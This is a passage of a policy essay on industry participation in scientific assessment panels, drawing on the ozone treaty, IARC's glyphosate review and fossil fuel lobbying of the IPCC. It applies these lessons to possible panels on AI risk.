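But aircraft still depend on halon 1301, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects the stock to run out around 2035, give or take four years. It knows of no new fire-fighting agents under development. It has suggested that governments consider whether to change the procedure for "essential use" exemptions, under which they could allow new production. One co-chair of the fire committee works for Collins Aerospace and another member works for Embraer, so the companies that may need an exemption are helping to describe the need for it. Governments discussed aviation's use of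 halon at their working group in July 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

Gareau attributes much of the CFC phase-out to economics. Large producers such as DuPont could absorb the cost of switching more easily than small ones, and some of their new chemicals earned up to ten times the returns on CFCs. Many of these chemicals were HCFCs, which also destroyed ozone, but at only 2–10% of the rate of CFCs. Parson would agree that companies took part because they expected to benefit, so the two accounts are compatible. But if Gareau is right, a panel with the same rules should do worse when the industry has no substitute to sell.

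### Methyl bromide

Governments brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992. Farmers used this toxic gas to sterilise soil before planting, especially for strawberries in California and tomatoes in Florida. The United States accounted for almost 40% of world use. Producers of the gas sat on the new technical committee from the start, and they had no plans to market alternatives.

In Parson's account, manufacturers and many users fought for the committee's first report, in 1994, to conclude that no alternatives existed, and attacked it when it came out. The organisers said this was the obstruction they had once feared from CFC producers but never met after admitting them. Even so, the committee found that less than 10% of 1991 use lacked a viable alternative. The following year, members' estimates of feasible cuts varied too widely to be much use to a government. Most thought a 50% cut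 by 2001 was feasible, but one minority thought users could end all use and another thought they could cut only a few per cent.

The industry didn't get the finding it wanted, and in 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide in 2005, with "critical use" exemptions. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualifies if losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. An exempted use of CFCs had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas for methyl bromide it could be enough that some strawberry growers would lose business to competitors. The government requesting the methyl bromide exemption judged the market disruption for itself.

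In 1998 the committee reported that alternatives to methyl bromide existed for 95% of its uses and that no crop needed it. The United States asked for large exemptions anyway, citing an economic analysis that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. At a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, the American delegation warned that refusing the exemptions could break up the domestic coalition behind the treaty. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave the treaty. Governments settled the 2005 exemptions at an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004.

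The American figures below come from Gareau, the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, and Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group citing EPA data.

| Year | US methyl bromide | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Use, the baseline for later cuts | About 25,000 tonnes |
| 2002 | Use | 7,674 tonnes |
| 2005 | Exemption granted | Almost 10,000 tonnes |
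| 2007 | Exemption granted | Over 5,000 tonnes |
| 2010 | Exemption requested | 15.7% of baseline, or about 4,000 tonnes |

The exemptions therefore allowed the United States to use up to 30% more in the first year of the ban than it had used three years earlier. Pesticide Action Network said they would nearly double American use, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. By 2009 the United States held over 90% of all exemptions worldwide.

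Accounts of the committee's part in this differ. Gareau says the committee found in 2003 that alternatives were viable for all strawberry and tomato growing, and that the exemption rules let the United States override it. *Balancing Expertise* (2019), a study of how the committee handled exemptions, blames the deadlock in Nairobi on its refusal to rule on countries' claims. The committee then recommended approving most of the requests. One member objected so strongly that, outside the Montreal meeting, she set up a table of melons, herbs and pistachios that farmers had grown without methyl bromide.

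By then company seats were probably not the main problem, because growers got most of what they wanted by persuading a government to request an exemption. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists 39 members, most of them government scientists, academics and consultants. Two came from fumigation firms and one from a fumigation association, while five worked for the US government, which wanted the largest exemption. Members who had helped prepare a request already had to withdraw from discussions of it.

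Governments rewrote the committee's procedures in Prague in November 2004. Under UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, a country requesting an exemption had to prove its case, and committee members had to declare their interests. The committee was to prefer candidates who had put more than one alternative to the chemical into practice. But it also had to give citations whenever it proposed a cut, and to submit its standard assumptions to governments for approval every year. A draft in UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) would have barred the committee from recommending cuts because of wasteful use unless a country was clearly neglecting basic precautions, but governments left that provision out.

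The parties also delayed agreeing on a form for declaring interests, and adopted full rules on disclosure and recusal only in 2012. The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank as alternatives spread. The committee received the last request in 2025, twenty years after the deadline, and none in 2026. The controls don't cover treating imported and exported goods for pests, which still uses about 8,000 tonnes of the chemical a year.

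### Pesticide companies and the pollinator assessment

Both ozone cases were about whether people could do without a chemical. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a UN-backed body, seated company scientists on an assessment that also had to judge harm. Its 2016 report on pollinators covered the effects of neonicotinoid insecticides on bees. Two of the report's lead authors worked for Bayer and Syngenta, which made these insecticides.

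In December 2014 the biologist Axel Hochkirch and two colleagues objected in a letter to *Nature* and called for rules on who could be an author. IPBES essentially replied that it chose experts as individuals for their knowledge, and that large mixed teams and outside review would prevent any one author from steering the text. It adopted a conflict of interest policy in January 2015, after work on the report had begun.

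The finished report doesn't look captured. It fairly described the evidence at the time, which was that neonicotinoids harmed bees in controlled experiments, that the few realistic field studies conflicted, and that a recent one had found damage to wild bees. Nobody can tell whether the wording would have been stronger without the two company authors, and that doubt is itself a drawback of including them. Their being a small minority among dozens of authors is only limited reassurance, because few of the others would have known as much about pesticide testing. Bayer and Syngenta compete for customers, but they had the same interest in this question, and both were suing to overturn European restrictions on their products.

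### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Inclusion seems to have worked best under four conditions, which the three cases met to different degrees:

| Condition | CFCs and halons | Methyl bromide | Pollinators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company experts had opposed interests | Yes: users and sellers of substitutes | Weakly: producers had no substitutes to sell | No: both firms made the suspect insecticides |
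| Governments had already decided to regulate | Yes | Yes, but with generous exemptions | Only in Europe, and the firms were in court |
| The question was about feasibility | Yes | Yes | Partly: also about harm |
| Others could check the claims | Yes: by trying substitutes and measuring the air | Partly: results varied with local conditions | Partly: there were few realistic field studies |

AI developers are fierce rivals, but mostly in the way Bayer and Syngenta are. Each would like to look safer than the others, but all would lose if a panel found the most capable models too dangerous to release. Rivalry could still help with narrower questions, because an engineer whose company already uses a safeguard can dispute a competitor's claim that it is impractical. Firms that buy AI systems, insure them or defend networks against them would bring more clearly opposed interests, much as the users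 of CFCs did.

Too much rivalry also discourages experts from sharing what they know. Parson found that they stopped doing so when a judgement could decide whether a particular firm succeeded or failed. AI developers guard their training methods closely, so their staff might say little of value in front of competitors.

The biggest difference from the ozone case is that no treaty requires AI developers to reduce a risk by a set date. An engineer who tells a panel that a costly safeguard is feasible may prompt a rule that her employer doesn't yet face, so she is in the same position as the industry experts of 1979. National and regional laws can change this. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate serious risks, which gives them some reason to find out how others do it. But the methyl bromide case suggests that a legal duty does little to change a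 company's incentives if the company can expect an exemption.

AI panels also deal largely with what models can do and how much harm they might cause, the questions on which a developer's staff have the most to lose. Some of the panels' questions are closer to the ozone panel's, such as what it costs to protect a model from theft or how long a round of safety testing takes. But if a company has not released a model, outsiders have nothing like an air sample to check the answers against.

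The case for seating developers' engineers is therefore strongest in small working groups that address practical questions and include people who could contradict them. On questions of harm, a panel could adopt the ozone panel's rule that members with a conflict of interest leave the decision to others but stay available to answer questions.

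## The case for taking companies' evidence but not their drafting: cancer and pesticide reviews

Under this third position, companies may submit data and point out factual errors, but people with no stake in the answer decide what the data mean and write the conclusions. Supporters think a panel can usually check a fact, whoever supplies it, but that a judgement is much harder to check. If a company reports that three mice out of fifty developed a tumour, another pathologist can look at the slides. Deciding whether three tumours are a warning or chance takes judgement, and a financial stake can do more damage there.

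The best-known working model is the Monographs programme of IARC, the WHO cancer agency whose study of second-hand smoke the tobacco companies tried to undermine. Since 1971 the programme's expert groups have reviewed chemicals, jobs, infections and habits that might cause cancer. They have placed 135 in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 98 in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic) and 329 in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic), according to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (2026).

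### Who does what at an IARC meeting

IARC (2019) sets out the current rules in a document called the Preamble. It gives participants these powers:

| Participant | Writes text | Joins discussions | Decides the classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on how people are exposed | Yes | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | When a chair allows it | No |
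| Observer | No | When a chair allows it | No |
| IARC staff | When a chair asks | Yes | No, but they explain the rules |

IARC chooses working group members for their expertise and for having no conflict of interest. Someone who has a conflict but knows a lot that the group needs can take part as an invited specialist. An engineer from a pesticide factory could describe how much of the chemical workers breathe in and answer questions all week, but could not write about the cancer studies or help to classify the chemical. The ozone panels decide case by case how far a member with a conflict must withdraw, whereas an invited specialist's limits apply from the start. Companies can also apply to send a scientist as an observer. IARC admits only a few observers and tries to balance their points of view.

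A review takes about two years. About a year before the review meeting, IARC announces the chemicals and asks for data and experts. Everyone it considers inviting first declares their jobs, consulting, research funding and relevant public statements. Two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report anything missing. Nobody may lobby the participants, who are asked to report any attempt. The group then meets in Lyon for about eight days. Smaller teams revise the drafts on exposure, human studies, animal studies and biological mechanisms before the whole group agrees on a classification. Someone with no connection to a study must lead the discussion of it.

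IARC does not release its drafts, so a company cannot submit written corrections as it can for an IPCC report. An observer who spots a mistake can speak only when a chair allows it. In this respect IARC is stricter than the third position requires.

### The rule on public evidence

Working groups generally review only studies that a journal has published or accepted. They may also use other final, public material, such as government reports and doctoral theses, if it is detailed enough for them to judge the methods. The aim is to let outsiders check the group's reasoning and stop people from citing results too early.

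For pesticides and medicines, companies can also make unpublished studies public through the regulator by a set date. The working group will consider these studies only if the public material is detailed enough for an independent reader to judge their quality, their results, and whether anyone has reported selectively. The last condition is meant to stop a company that ran six mouse studies from releasing only the two that found nothing.

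### Three verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Monsanto developed it and sold it as Roundup, and Bayer bought the company in 2018. Three expert bodies reviewed it within about fourteen months:

| Body | Date | What it assessed | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IARC | March 2015 | Whether glyphosate, including products that contain it, can cause cancer | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
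| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | Late 2015 | Whether glyphosate itself can cause cancer, and what exposure is safe | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |
| Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), run by WHO and the UN's food agency | May 2016 | Whether glyphosate in food is likely to cause cancer | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet |

People often explain the split by the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause cancer, and its risk is the probability that it will at a given level of exposure. IARC assesses only hazards, and WHO's *Food safety* page describes IARC's work and the JMPR's as complementary.

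The JMPR could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but people eat very little of it. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) puts European consumers' long-term intake at about 0.5% of the acceptable daily amount. Mice in one of the studies that worried IARC ate roughly 400,000 times as much as those consumers, relative to body weight. The JMPR and IARC could therefore both be right.

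But it doesn't explain EFSA's conclusion, because EFSA's *Glyphosate* announcement said the chemical was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, and IARC had reached the opposite view on that same question.

IARC also assessed both glyphosate and the weedkillers made from it, while EFSA assessed the active ingredient and left each product to national authorities. The weedkillers also contain surfactants, some of which are far more poisonous to cells than glyphosate. Tarazona and colleagues, who worked at EFSA and at the German institute that drafted the EU assessment, point to many laboratory studies in which the product caused damage and glyphosate alone did not. This difference in scope probably explains part of the disagreement over whether glyphosate damages DNA. It can't explain the disagreement over the mouse studies, because those mice ate glyphosate itself.

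### The same tumours, counted differently

EFSA also had more evidence from animal studies. IARC used one published rat study and six company-funded studies (two in mice and four in rats) that it knew only from regulators' published summaries. EFSA had the companies' full reports and five more studies it considered valid.

The results for haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, show how much the extra studies mattered. The table gives the number of male mice with tumours, with the daily dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight in brackets. The numbers are from Tarazona and colleagues.

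| Company study | Used by | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | IARC and EFSA | 0 of 48 | 0 of 49 (157) | 1 of 50 (814) | 0 of 49 (4,841) |
| 1993 | IARC and EFSA | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 (100) | 0 of 50 (300) | 4 of 50 (1,000) |
| 1997 | EFSA only | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 (165) | 0 of 50 (838) | 2 of 50 (4,348) |
| 2009 | EFSA only | 2 of 51 | 1 of 51 (71) | 2 of 51 (234) | 1 of 51 (810) |

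One way to analyse the 1993 study is a *pairwise comparison* between the high-dose mice and the mice that got no glyphosate. If four tumours fell at random among those 100 mice, all four would land in the high-dose group about one time in 17. This narrowly misses the usual standard of one in 20, so the result is not statistically significant. Another way is a *trend test*, which checks whether tumours increase with dose across all four groups. If four tumours fell at random among all 200 mice, they would all land in the high-dose group only about one time in 280, which is significant by a wide margin.

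IARC relied on the trend. EFSA gave weight to the lack of a significant pairwise result and checked whether other studies had similar results. In the 1983 study, mice on almost five times the dose had no such tumours. In the 2009 study, the mice that ate no glyphosate had as many as any other group. The 1997 study found a trend, but at more than four times the recommended maximum dose, where EFSA's experts thought general poisoning might be responsible.

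Christopher Portier and 93 other scientists defended IARC in a 2016 commentary, *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*. They argue that the unpublished studies support IARC because those studies contained further trends for kidney tumours, haemangiosarcoma and lymphoma. They say the mice on the highest doses showed no serious signs of poisoning. They also object that EFSA's German drafters compared the results with tumour rates from studies of mice from a different strain or time.

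They have the stronger argument about statistics. Trend tests are more powerful when tumours are rare, and a regulator that requires both tests to be positive will miss more real effects. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a workshop report published in 2022, adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines treat a significant result on either test as enough to reject chance as the explanation. The workshop concluded that differing judgements of the animal evidence contributed more to the split between IARC and the regulators than the distinction between hazard and risk or the difference between products.

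EFSA has the better argument about consistency. If scientists examine a dozen studies for ten kinds of tumour in both sexes, they make 240 comparisons, and a one-in-20 standard could produce up to a dozen false alarms, though in practice fewer, because very rare tumours seldom reach significance. Some of the trends could therefore easily be due to chance. The extra company studies did not settle this, because each side could find support in them.

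IARC and EFSA had the same human evidence. IARC relied on studies that asked people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, about their past use of weedkillers. EFSA's experts gave more weight to a large American study that followed farmers over time and found a relative risk of 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9. That range is compatible with no effect and with a substantial one. The study included only 92 lymphoma cases, against 650 in the pooled American studies that IARC used, and half the farmers had been followed for less than seven years. IARC called the human evidence "limited", meaning that a causal link was credible but that chance or flaws in the studies could also explain the association. Most of EFSA's experts called it "very limited", which was too weak to support a classification.

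Keeping companies out of the drafting does not make experts agree, and the argument over glyphosate has continued. The US Supreme Court ruled for Bayer in June 2026, but on jurisdiction, not on cancer (Maurin, 2026, *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*). In September US agencies widened their own review (Gillam, 2026, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*). Two months later, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, which the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity welcomed in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). The science blogger Health Nerd replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that the analyses had no new data and showed little sign of a link.

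### What Monsanto did

Thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto after IARC's decision. In 2017 a judge let a law firm representing some of them release the company's internal documents, as *Strategic science translation in emerging science* recounts.

The documents showed that Monsanto had started working on its response before IARC's experts met. A February 2015 plan included the aim to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. Staff also supplied a draft to Henry Miller, a former US Food and Drug Administration official, who published an article in Forbes under his own name attacking IARC. Forbes removed it in 2017. *Poisoning Regulation, Research, Health, and the Environment*, a critical article on glyphosate in Canada, uses Miller as an example of what it calls ghost-management, in which companies secretly shape what scientists and commentators publish.

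In another email from February 2015, a Monsanto scientist suggested that company staff write parts of a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign. He said the company had done this with a review of glyphosate's safety published in 2000, which regulators had cited for years. Monsanto denied ghostwriting it. The journal retracted the review in 2025, partly because it had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies and left out those of other companies. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026) argues for reversing the retraction because later reviewers read the missing studies and reached similar conclusions, though that would not show who wrote the 2000 review.

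Monsanto clearly had the intent that Carpenter and Moss look for in a case of capture, and acted on it, but IARC did not change its classification. IARC's rules helped in one respect, by letting its staff screen out review articles because they contain no original data. A ghostwritten review would therefore not count as evidence, however often others cited it. Such a review could still influence regulators and journalists, and independence had much the same limit in the tobacco case.

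### Criticism of IARC's own process

Industry's main complaint is that IARC holds its own work to a lower standard than the studies it reviews. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, objects that IARC rejects most studies that have not been independently peer reviewed but does not send its own reports to outside reviewers. IARC answers that a working group's meeting is the peer review, because members check drafts they did not write. This is only partly convincing, because the people who check the drafts are also responsible for the conclusion, and the public never sees what they changed.

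IARC's side has also drawn complaints about conflicts of interest. Portier attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist because he was working for an environmental group, and he later became a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto. He had no vote on the classification, so the rules worked as intended at the meeting. But his later work matters when judging his defence of IARC, just as Tarazona's job at EFSA matters when judging his defence of EFSA. The Preamble now expects working group members to refrain from paid work related to the chemical until IARC publishes the full report.

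Pearce and colleagues, in *IARC Monographs* (2015), examined earlier criticisms of the programme and found them unconvincing. They pointed out that scientists' disagreement with a result does not show that the process failed. IARC's advisers took a similar view after the glyphosate dispute, but still saw room for improvement. Their *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) warned that people had begun to dismiss findings that hurt their interests, and recommended full transparency and disclosure in response.

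### Aspartame: a second test

At WHO's governing assembly in 2017, Brazil and the United States asked for better coordination with IARC (IP-Watch, 2017). WHO handled the next big disagreement between its bodies, over the sweetener aspartame in 2023, more carefully. IARC and WHO's expert committee on food additives announced the results of their reviews together.

IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic, because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. The food additives committee saw no good reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, this is 2,800 milligrams a day, or nine to fourteen cans of diet drink containing 200 to 300 milligrams each. The two results are easier to reconcile than those on glyphosate, since weak evidence that something causes cancer is compatible with a judgement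 that normal amounts are safe.

The dispute was instead about who sat on the food additives committee. US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, reported that several members had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, which is partly funded by food and drinks companies and had earlier taken tobacco money. WHO's general position is that such experts serve as individuals, declare their interests beforehand and step aside if WHO finds a conflict. In this case, that safeguard works only if WHO counts unpaid work for an industry-funded institute as a conflict.

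Greenpeace had made the same complaint about glyphosate in 2016. It pointed out that two members of the JMPR, Alan Boobis and Angelo Moretto, had ties to the institute, whose European branch got most of its funding from private companies, including glyphosate producers. No one has shown that these ties changed the result in either case. But both panels reached the more reassuring conclusion, and critics could blame their members' connections without discussing the evidence.

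WHO and IARC have since put their division of labour in writing. Under IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), IARC identifies hazards and WHO's headquarters analyses the risk at particular exposures.

### Does the rule on public evidence exclude too much?

Critics say that a panel that ignores good studies because they are unpublished will sometimes get the answer wrong. The glyphosate case gives them some support, and not only from company data. In 2017 Reuters reported on the court testimony of Aaron Blair, who had chaired IARC's meeting. Blair had known in 2015 about newer, unpublished results from the American study of farmers, which showed no link with lymphoma. He agreed that they would have made the "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely. Later in 2017 the researchers published updated results on more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides, and again found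 no overall link.

Defenders reply that a panel can't expect anyone to trust a conclusion that rests on secret data. Portier and colleagues complain that nobody outside the German institute could check its claim that unpublished studies had found no damage to DNA. The EU assessment also had most of its references blacked out and did not name its authors. IARC can reopen a classification when new results come out, so the rule may delay the use of good data without permanently excluding it. A company that wants IARC to read a favourable pesticide study can make it public.

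This is a good reply for favourable studies but not for damaging ones, which a company can keep out of the review by not releasing them. Regulators can refuse to approve a pesticide until they have seen the required tests, but IARC has no such power. Its rule is workable partly because regulators have already obtained a lot of evidence and published summaries. If an AI panel adopted the same rule and no one had a similar power to require evidence from developers, the panel would have to ignore most of what developers know about their unreleased models.

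### Does the supplier still shape the result?

The other main objection is that controlling the evidence matters more than controlling the conclusions. Almost everything IARC knew about glyphosate and cancer in animals came from companies, because it could use only one published rat study of the pure chemical. The companies chose which laboratories to hire and, within limits, which doses to test. A study with 50 animals in each group can also miss a cancer risk. If glyphosate gave an otherwise very rare tumour to 2% of mice, a group of 50 would contain no cases about a third of the time.

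Yet IARC concluded from the companies' own studies that there was sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, which is probably the best argument for the third position. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome read the companies' data and reached a conclusion the companies hated. The companies also had less freedom in how they ran the tests than the objection suggests, because laboratories must follow international guidelines. EU rules now require companies to give notice of their studies in advance. AI developers have more freedom, as there are few agreed standards for how hard a company must try to make a model do something dangerous before reporting that the model didn't.

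If company data regularly misled regulators, one would also expect the EU to be consistently more lenient than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared the two on 53 pesticides and found that they agreed on about half. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11. This is mildly reassuring, although IARC was stricter mostly in its recent reviews, and both bodies would miss a danger that no study had revealed. Landrigan and Belpoggi (2018), in *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides*, therefore want scientists without industry funding to run new studies. Few defenders of the third position would object, but the studies would need funding.

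The EU review also shows that accepting companies' evidence can lead regulators to accept their drafting. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* says that the German institute found the number of industry papers overwhelming and adapted a literature review by the manufacturers' task force instead of writing its own. EFSA then showed its conclusions to company representatives before publication, but not to campaign groups. The article says the companies appear to have made changes to the text, while EFSA said such changes were normally limited to factual errors and typos. The third position allows companies to correct errors, but outsiders can't tell a correction from a redraft unless they can see what the company asked for and what the panel changed.

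## What fossil fuel companies gained from taking part in the IPCC

Fossil fuel companies have taken part in the IPCC since its first report in 1990. Lawsuits, leaks and freedom-of-information requests have since revealed much of what they wanted from it, and anyone can compare that with what the panel published. The IPCC is therefore probably the best available test of whether industry participation changes an assessment's conclusions. The companies seem to have failed almost completely to change the conclusions on physical science. The record on the costs of climate policy is less clear, but the companies gained a good deal in that area without having to change the panel's text.

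### An objection from the floor

Brian Flannery joined Exxon in 1980 and became one of its top climate modellers. In his early work, he agreed with independent scientists that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, according to Inside Climate News' *Brian Flannery*. By 1990 he was Exxon's leading spokesman on climate science. He attended the meeting that finalised the IPCC's first report as an observer for the International Petroleum Industry Environmental Conservation Association (IPIECA), the oil industry's main channel to the UN.

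Jeremy Leggett, who attended for Greenpeace, described the exchange in his book *The Carbon War*, which the climate news outlet Drilled quotes. The draft stated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by 60–80% to stop the gas building up in the atmosphere. Flannery asked for clarification, citing scientists' uncertainty about how carbon behaves in the climate system. Climatologists from Britain, Germany and the United States answered that the uncertainties were real but did not undermine the need for deep cuts. Nobody supported Flannery, and the panel ignored his request.

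Leggett was a campaigner, and neither Flannery nor ExxonMobil responded to Drilled's questions. But his account is not very damning, since it describes an observer making a scientific point in public, experts answering it, and the text staying the same.

### The Global Climate Coalition

American companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a few months after the IPCC's founding. It grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years, according to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022). Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up nearly half of the members. Oil and gas made up only about 15%, although the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, represented all the major oil companies. The coalition argued throughout that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would be ruinously expensive,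 and that any treaty had to bind developing countries too.

From 1994 to 1996, the Global Climate Coalition spent $182,650 on an "IPCC tracker" fund, about 30% of its committee spending, according to DeSmog's *How Big Oil Tried to Capture the UN Intergovernmental Panel*. The fund paid for corporate scientists to attend IPCC meetings and for reports on the panel's findings. The coalition also asked member companies to put their own people forward as IPCC authors.

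Representatives of the Global Climate Coalition did not always say whom they represented. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), 45 people from the coalition or its member companies attended the 1996 conference of the UN climate treaty. Only 28 registered under the coalition's name, and the other 17 registered under eight other organisations. Afterwards they compared notes and drafted language to submit to the IPCC. A government delegate who heard the same point from three organisations could easily have mistaken one lobby's position for three independent opinions.

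The coalition's minutes record one clear success with the IPCC's text. The coalition proposed wording that would let a wider range of evidence into the panel's technical papers. According to the minutes, the IPCC accepted this "almost in its entirety" after lobbying and "assistance from several countries". The IPCC told DeSmog that technical papers only restate material from the main assessments and that it had published just six in thirty years, so the success was small.

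The coalition's publicity did not reflect what its own experts knew. In 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired its science committee, drafted a primer that accepted human-caused climate change, examined the theories of well-known sceptics one by one and found them "not convincing". The committee deleted the section on the sceptics before publication, and the coalition went on citing some of them. An IPCC author who consulted the published primer would have learned the coalition's public position, which was quite different from the view of its best-informed member.

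### Chapter 8

The IPCC's second report, published in December 1995, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The evidence for this was in Chapter 8, where a team led by Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California examined whether the climate was changing by more than its natural ups and downs, and whether people were the cause. Their findings, if correct, undermined the coalition's main argument.

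In 1996 the coalition circulated a memo, "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'?", accusing Santer of deleting statements of uncertainty for political reasons and bypassing peer review. It also placed advertisements demanding that the IPCC reissue the report. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who had worked for the tobacco industry, made similar charges in the Wall Street Journal.

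Santer had revised the chapter after governments met in Madrid in November 1995, in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as IPCC procedures required. The coalition presented this ordinary revision as fraud. Its charge sounded plausible because few readers knew the procedures, and because the text had changed after the experts reviewed it.

The attack failed with its intended audience. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and the American Meteorological Society publicly backed Santer. Before treaty talks in Geneva that July, the State Department asked the coalition for its views and received a paper that questioned Santer's integrity. At the talks, the United States announced that it would support a binding treaty, and member countries endorsed the IPCC's report. An IPCC official told Brulle that the coalition's effort was "totally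 ineffective". BP left the coalition in October.

It still hurt Santer, whose family had suffered under the Nazis and who found the word "cleansing" deeply disturbing. Other scientists could see what might happen to them if they led a chapter like his. It's hard to know whether this made any of them more cautious, because there is no record of what they decided not to write.

Similar campaigns continue. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* describes one against Friederike Otto, a coordinating lead author for AR7 who studies how much global warming contributes to particular disasters. Her critics argue that she does this work to help lawsuits against oil companies. This is a fairer challenge than the charge against Santer because it concerns an author's interests, and people who question the interests of oil company staff should expect the same questions about other authors.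 Under the IPCC's distinction, hoping that such lawsuits succeed would be a bias, while taking a fee from the plaintiffs would be a conflict of interest.

Haroon Kheshgi, Exxon's principal climate scientist, was a contributing author to Chapter 8, which Exxon's allies were attacking. In 2000 the company, by then ExxonMobil, nonetheless ran an advertisement claiming that scientists could not attribute recent warming to human causes. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's publicity, told the US Senate that the company had also dismissed the IPCC's 1995 conclusion as "not peer-reviewed" (Supran (2024), in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*).

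This counts against one argument for including company experts, that a company will more readily accept a conclusion its own people helped to reach. An engineer on an ozone panel could change how her firm cleaned circuit boards, but Kheshgi could not change what ExxonMobil's public affairs department published in a newspaper. He was also only a contributing author, so he had no part in deciding the conclusion.

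ExxonMobil (2015) accused its critics of cherry-picking employees' statements. It pointed to nearly 40 years of support for climate research, more than 50 peer-reviewed publications, and the IPCC's choice of ExxonMobil scientists as authors of the past four major assessments. Supran doesn't dispute the quality of the research. He and his colleagues found that most of the warming projections by Exxon's scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. He objects that the company's advertising contradicted those projections, which ExxonMobil cannot rebut by citing the quality of its research.

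### A lead author and a memo

Flannery, whose objection the scientists had rejected in 1990, was a lead author in the IPCC's mitigation group from 1998 to 2004 and helped to write the third report. No published document shows what he changed, if anything. Kheshgi worked on several chapters of that report and on its summary for policymakers. The report came out in 2001 and concluded that human activities had caused most of the warming of the past 50 years, a stronger finding than the one in 1995.

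ExxonMobil also tried to change who ran the panel. On 6 February 2001, seventeen days after George W. Bush became president, its lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House. Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team* reproduces it. Randol asked whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the atmospheric chemist who chaired the IPCC, "replaced now". He also asked whether three American officials, whom he named, had "been removed from their positions of influence", and suggested giving roles to Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two of the scientists the industry's campaigns relied on.

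In April 2002 the State Department declined to renominate Watson. Revkin (2002) reported in *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* that energy lobbyists had spent a year urging his removal. White House officials said that Randol's memo had no bearing on the decision. On 19 April governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, in his place by 76 votes to 49. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had obtained the memo, said in *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) that lobbyists for ExxonMobil and the utility Southern Company had worked with oil-exporting countries in Geneva to gather the votes.

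ExxonMobil got what it asked for, but others wanted the same outcome. India had nominated Pachauri the previous September, and many developing countries wanted a larger role in the IPCC. *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) reports three reasons delegates gave for the American vote: it would improve relations with India, it would look like support for developing countries, and a panel without an American chair would carry less weight in Washington. Watson would have kept his post if fourteen governments had changed sides, so American backing might have been decisive. Nobody can say whether the Bush administration would have backed him if Randol had never written.

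The change of chair doesn't seem to have softened the panel's findings. When Pachauri took office, he said the world needed to go far beyond the emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The panel's 2007 report, published while he was chair, found human influence on the climate more certain than the 2001 report had.

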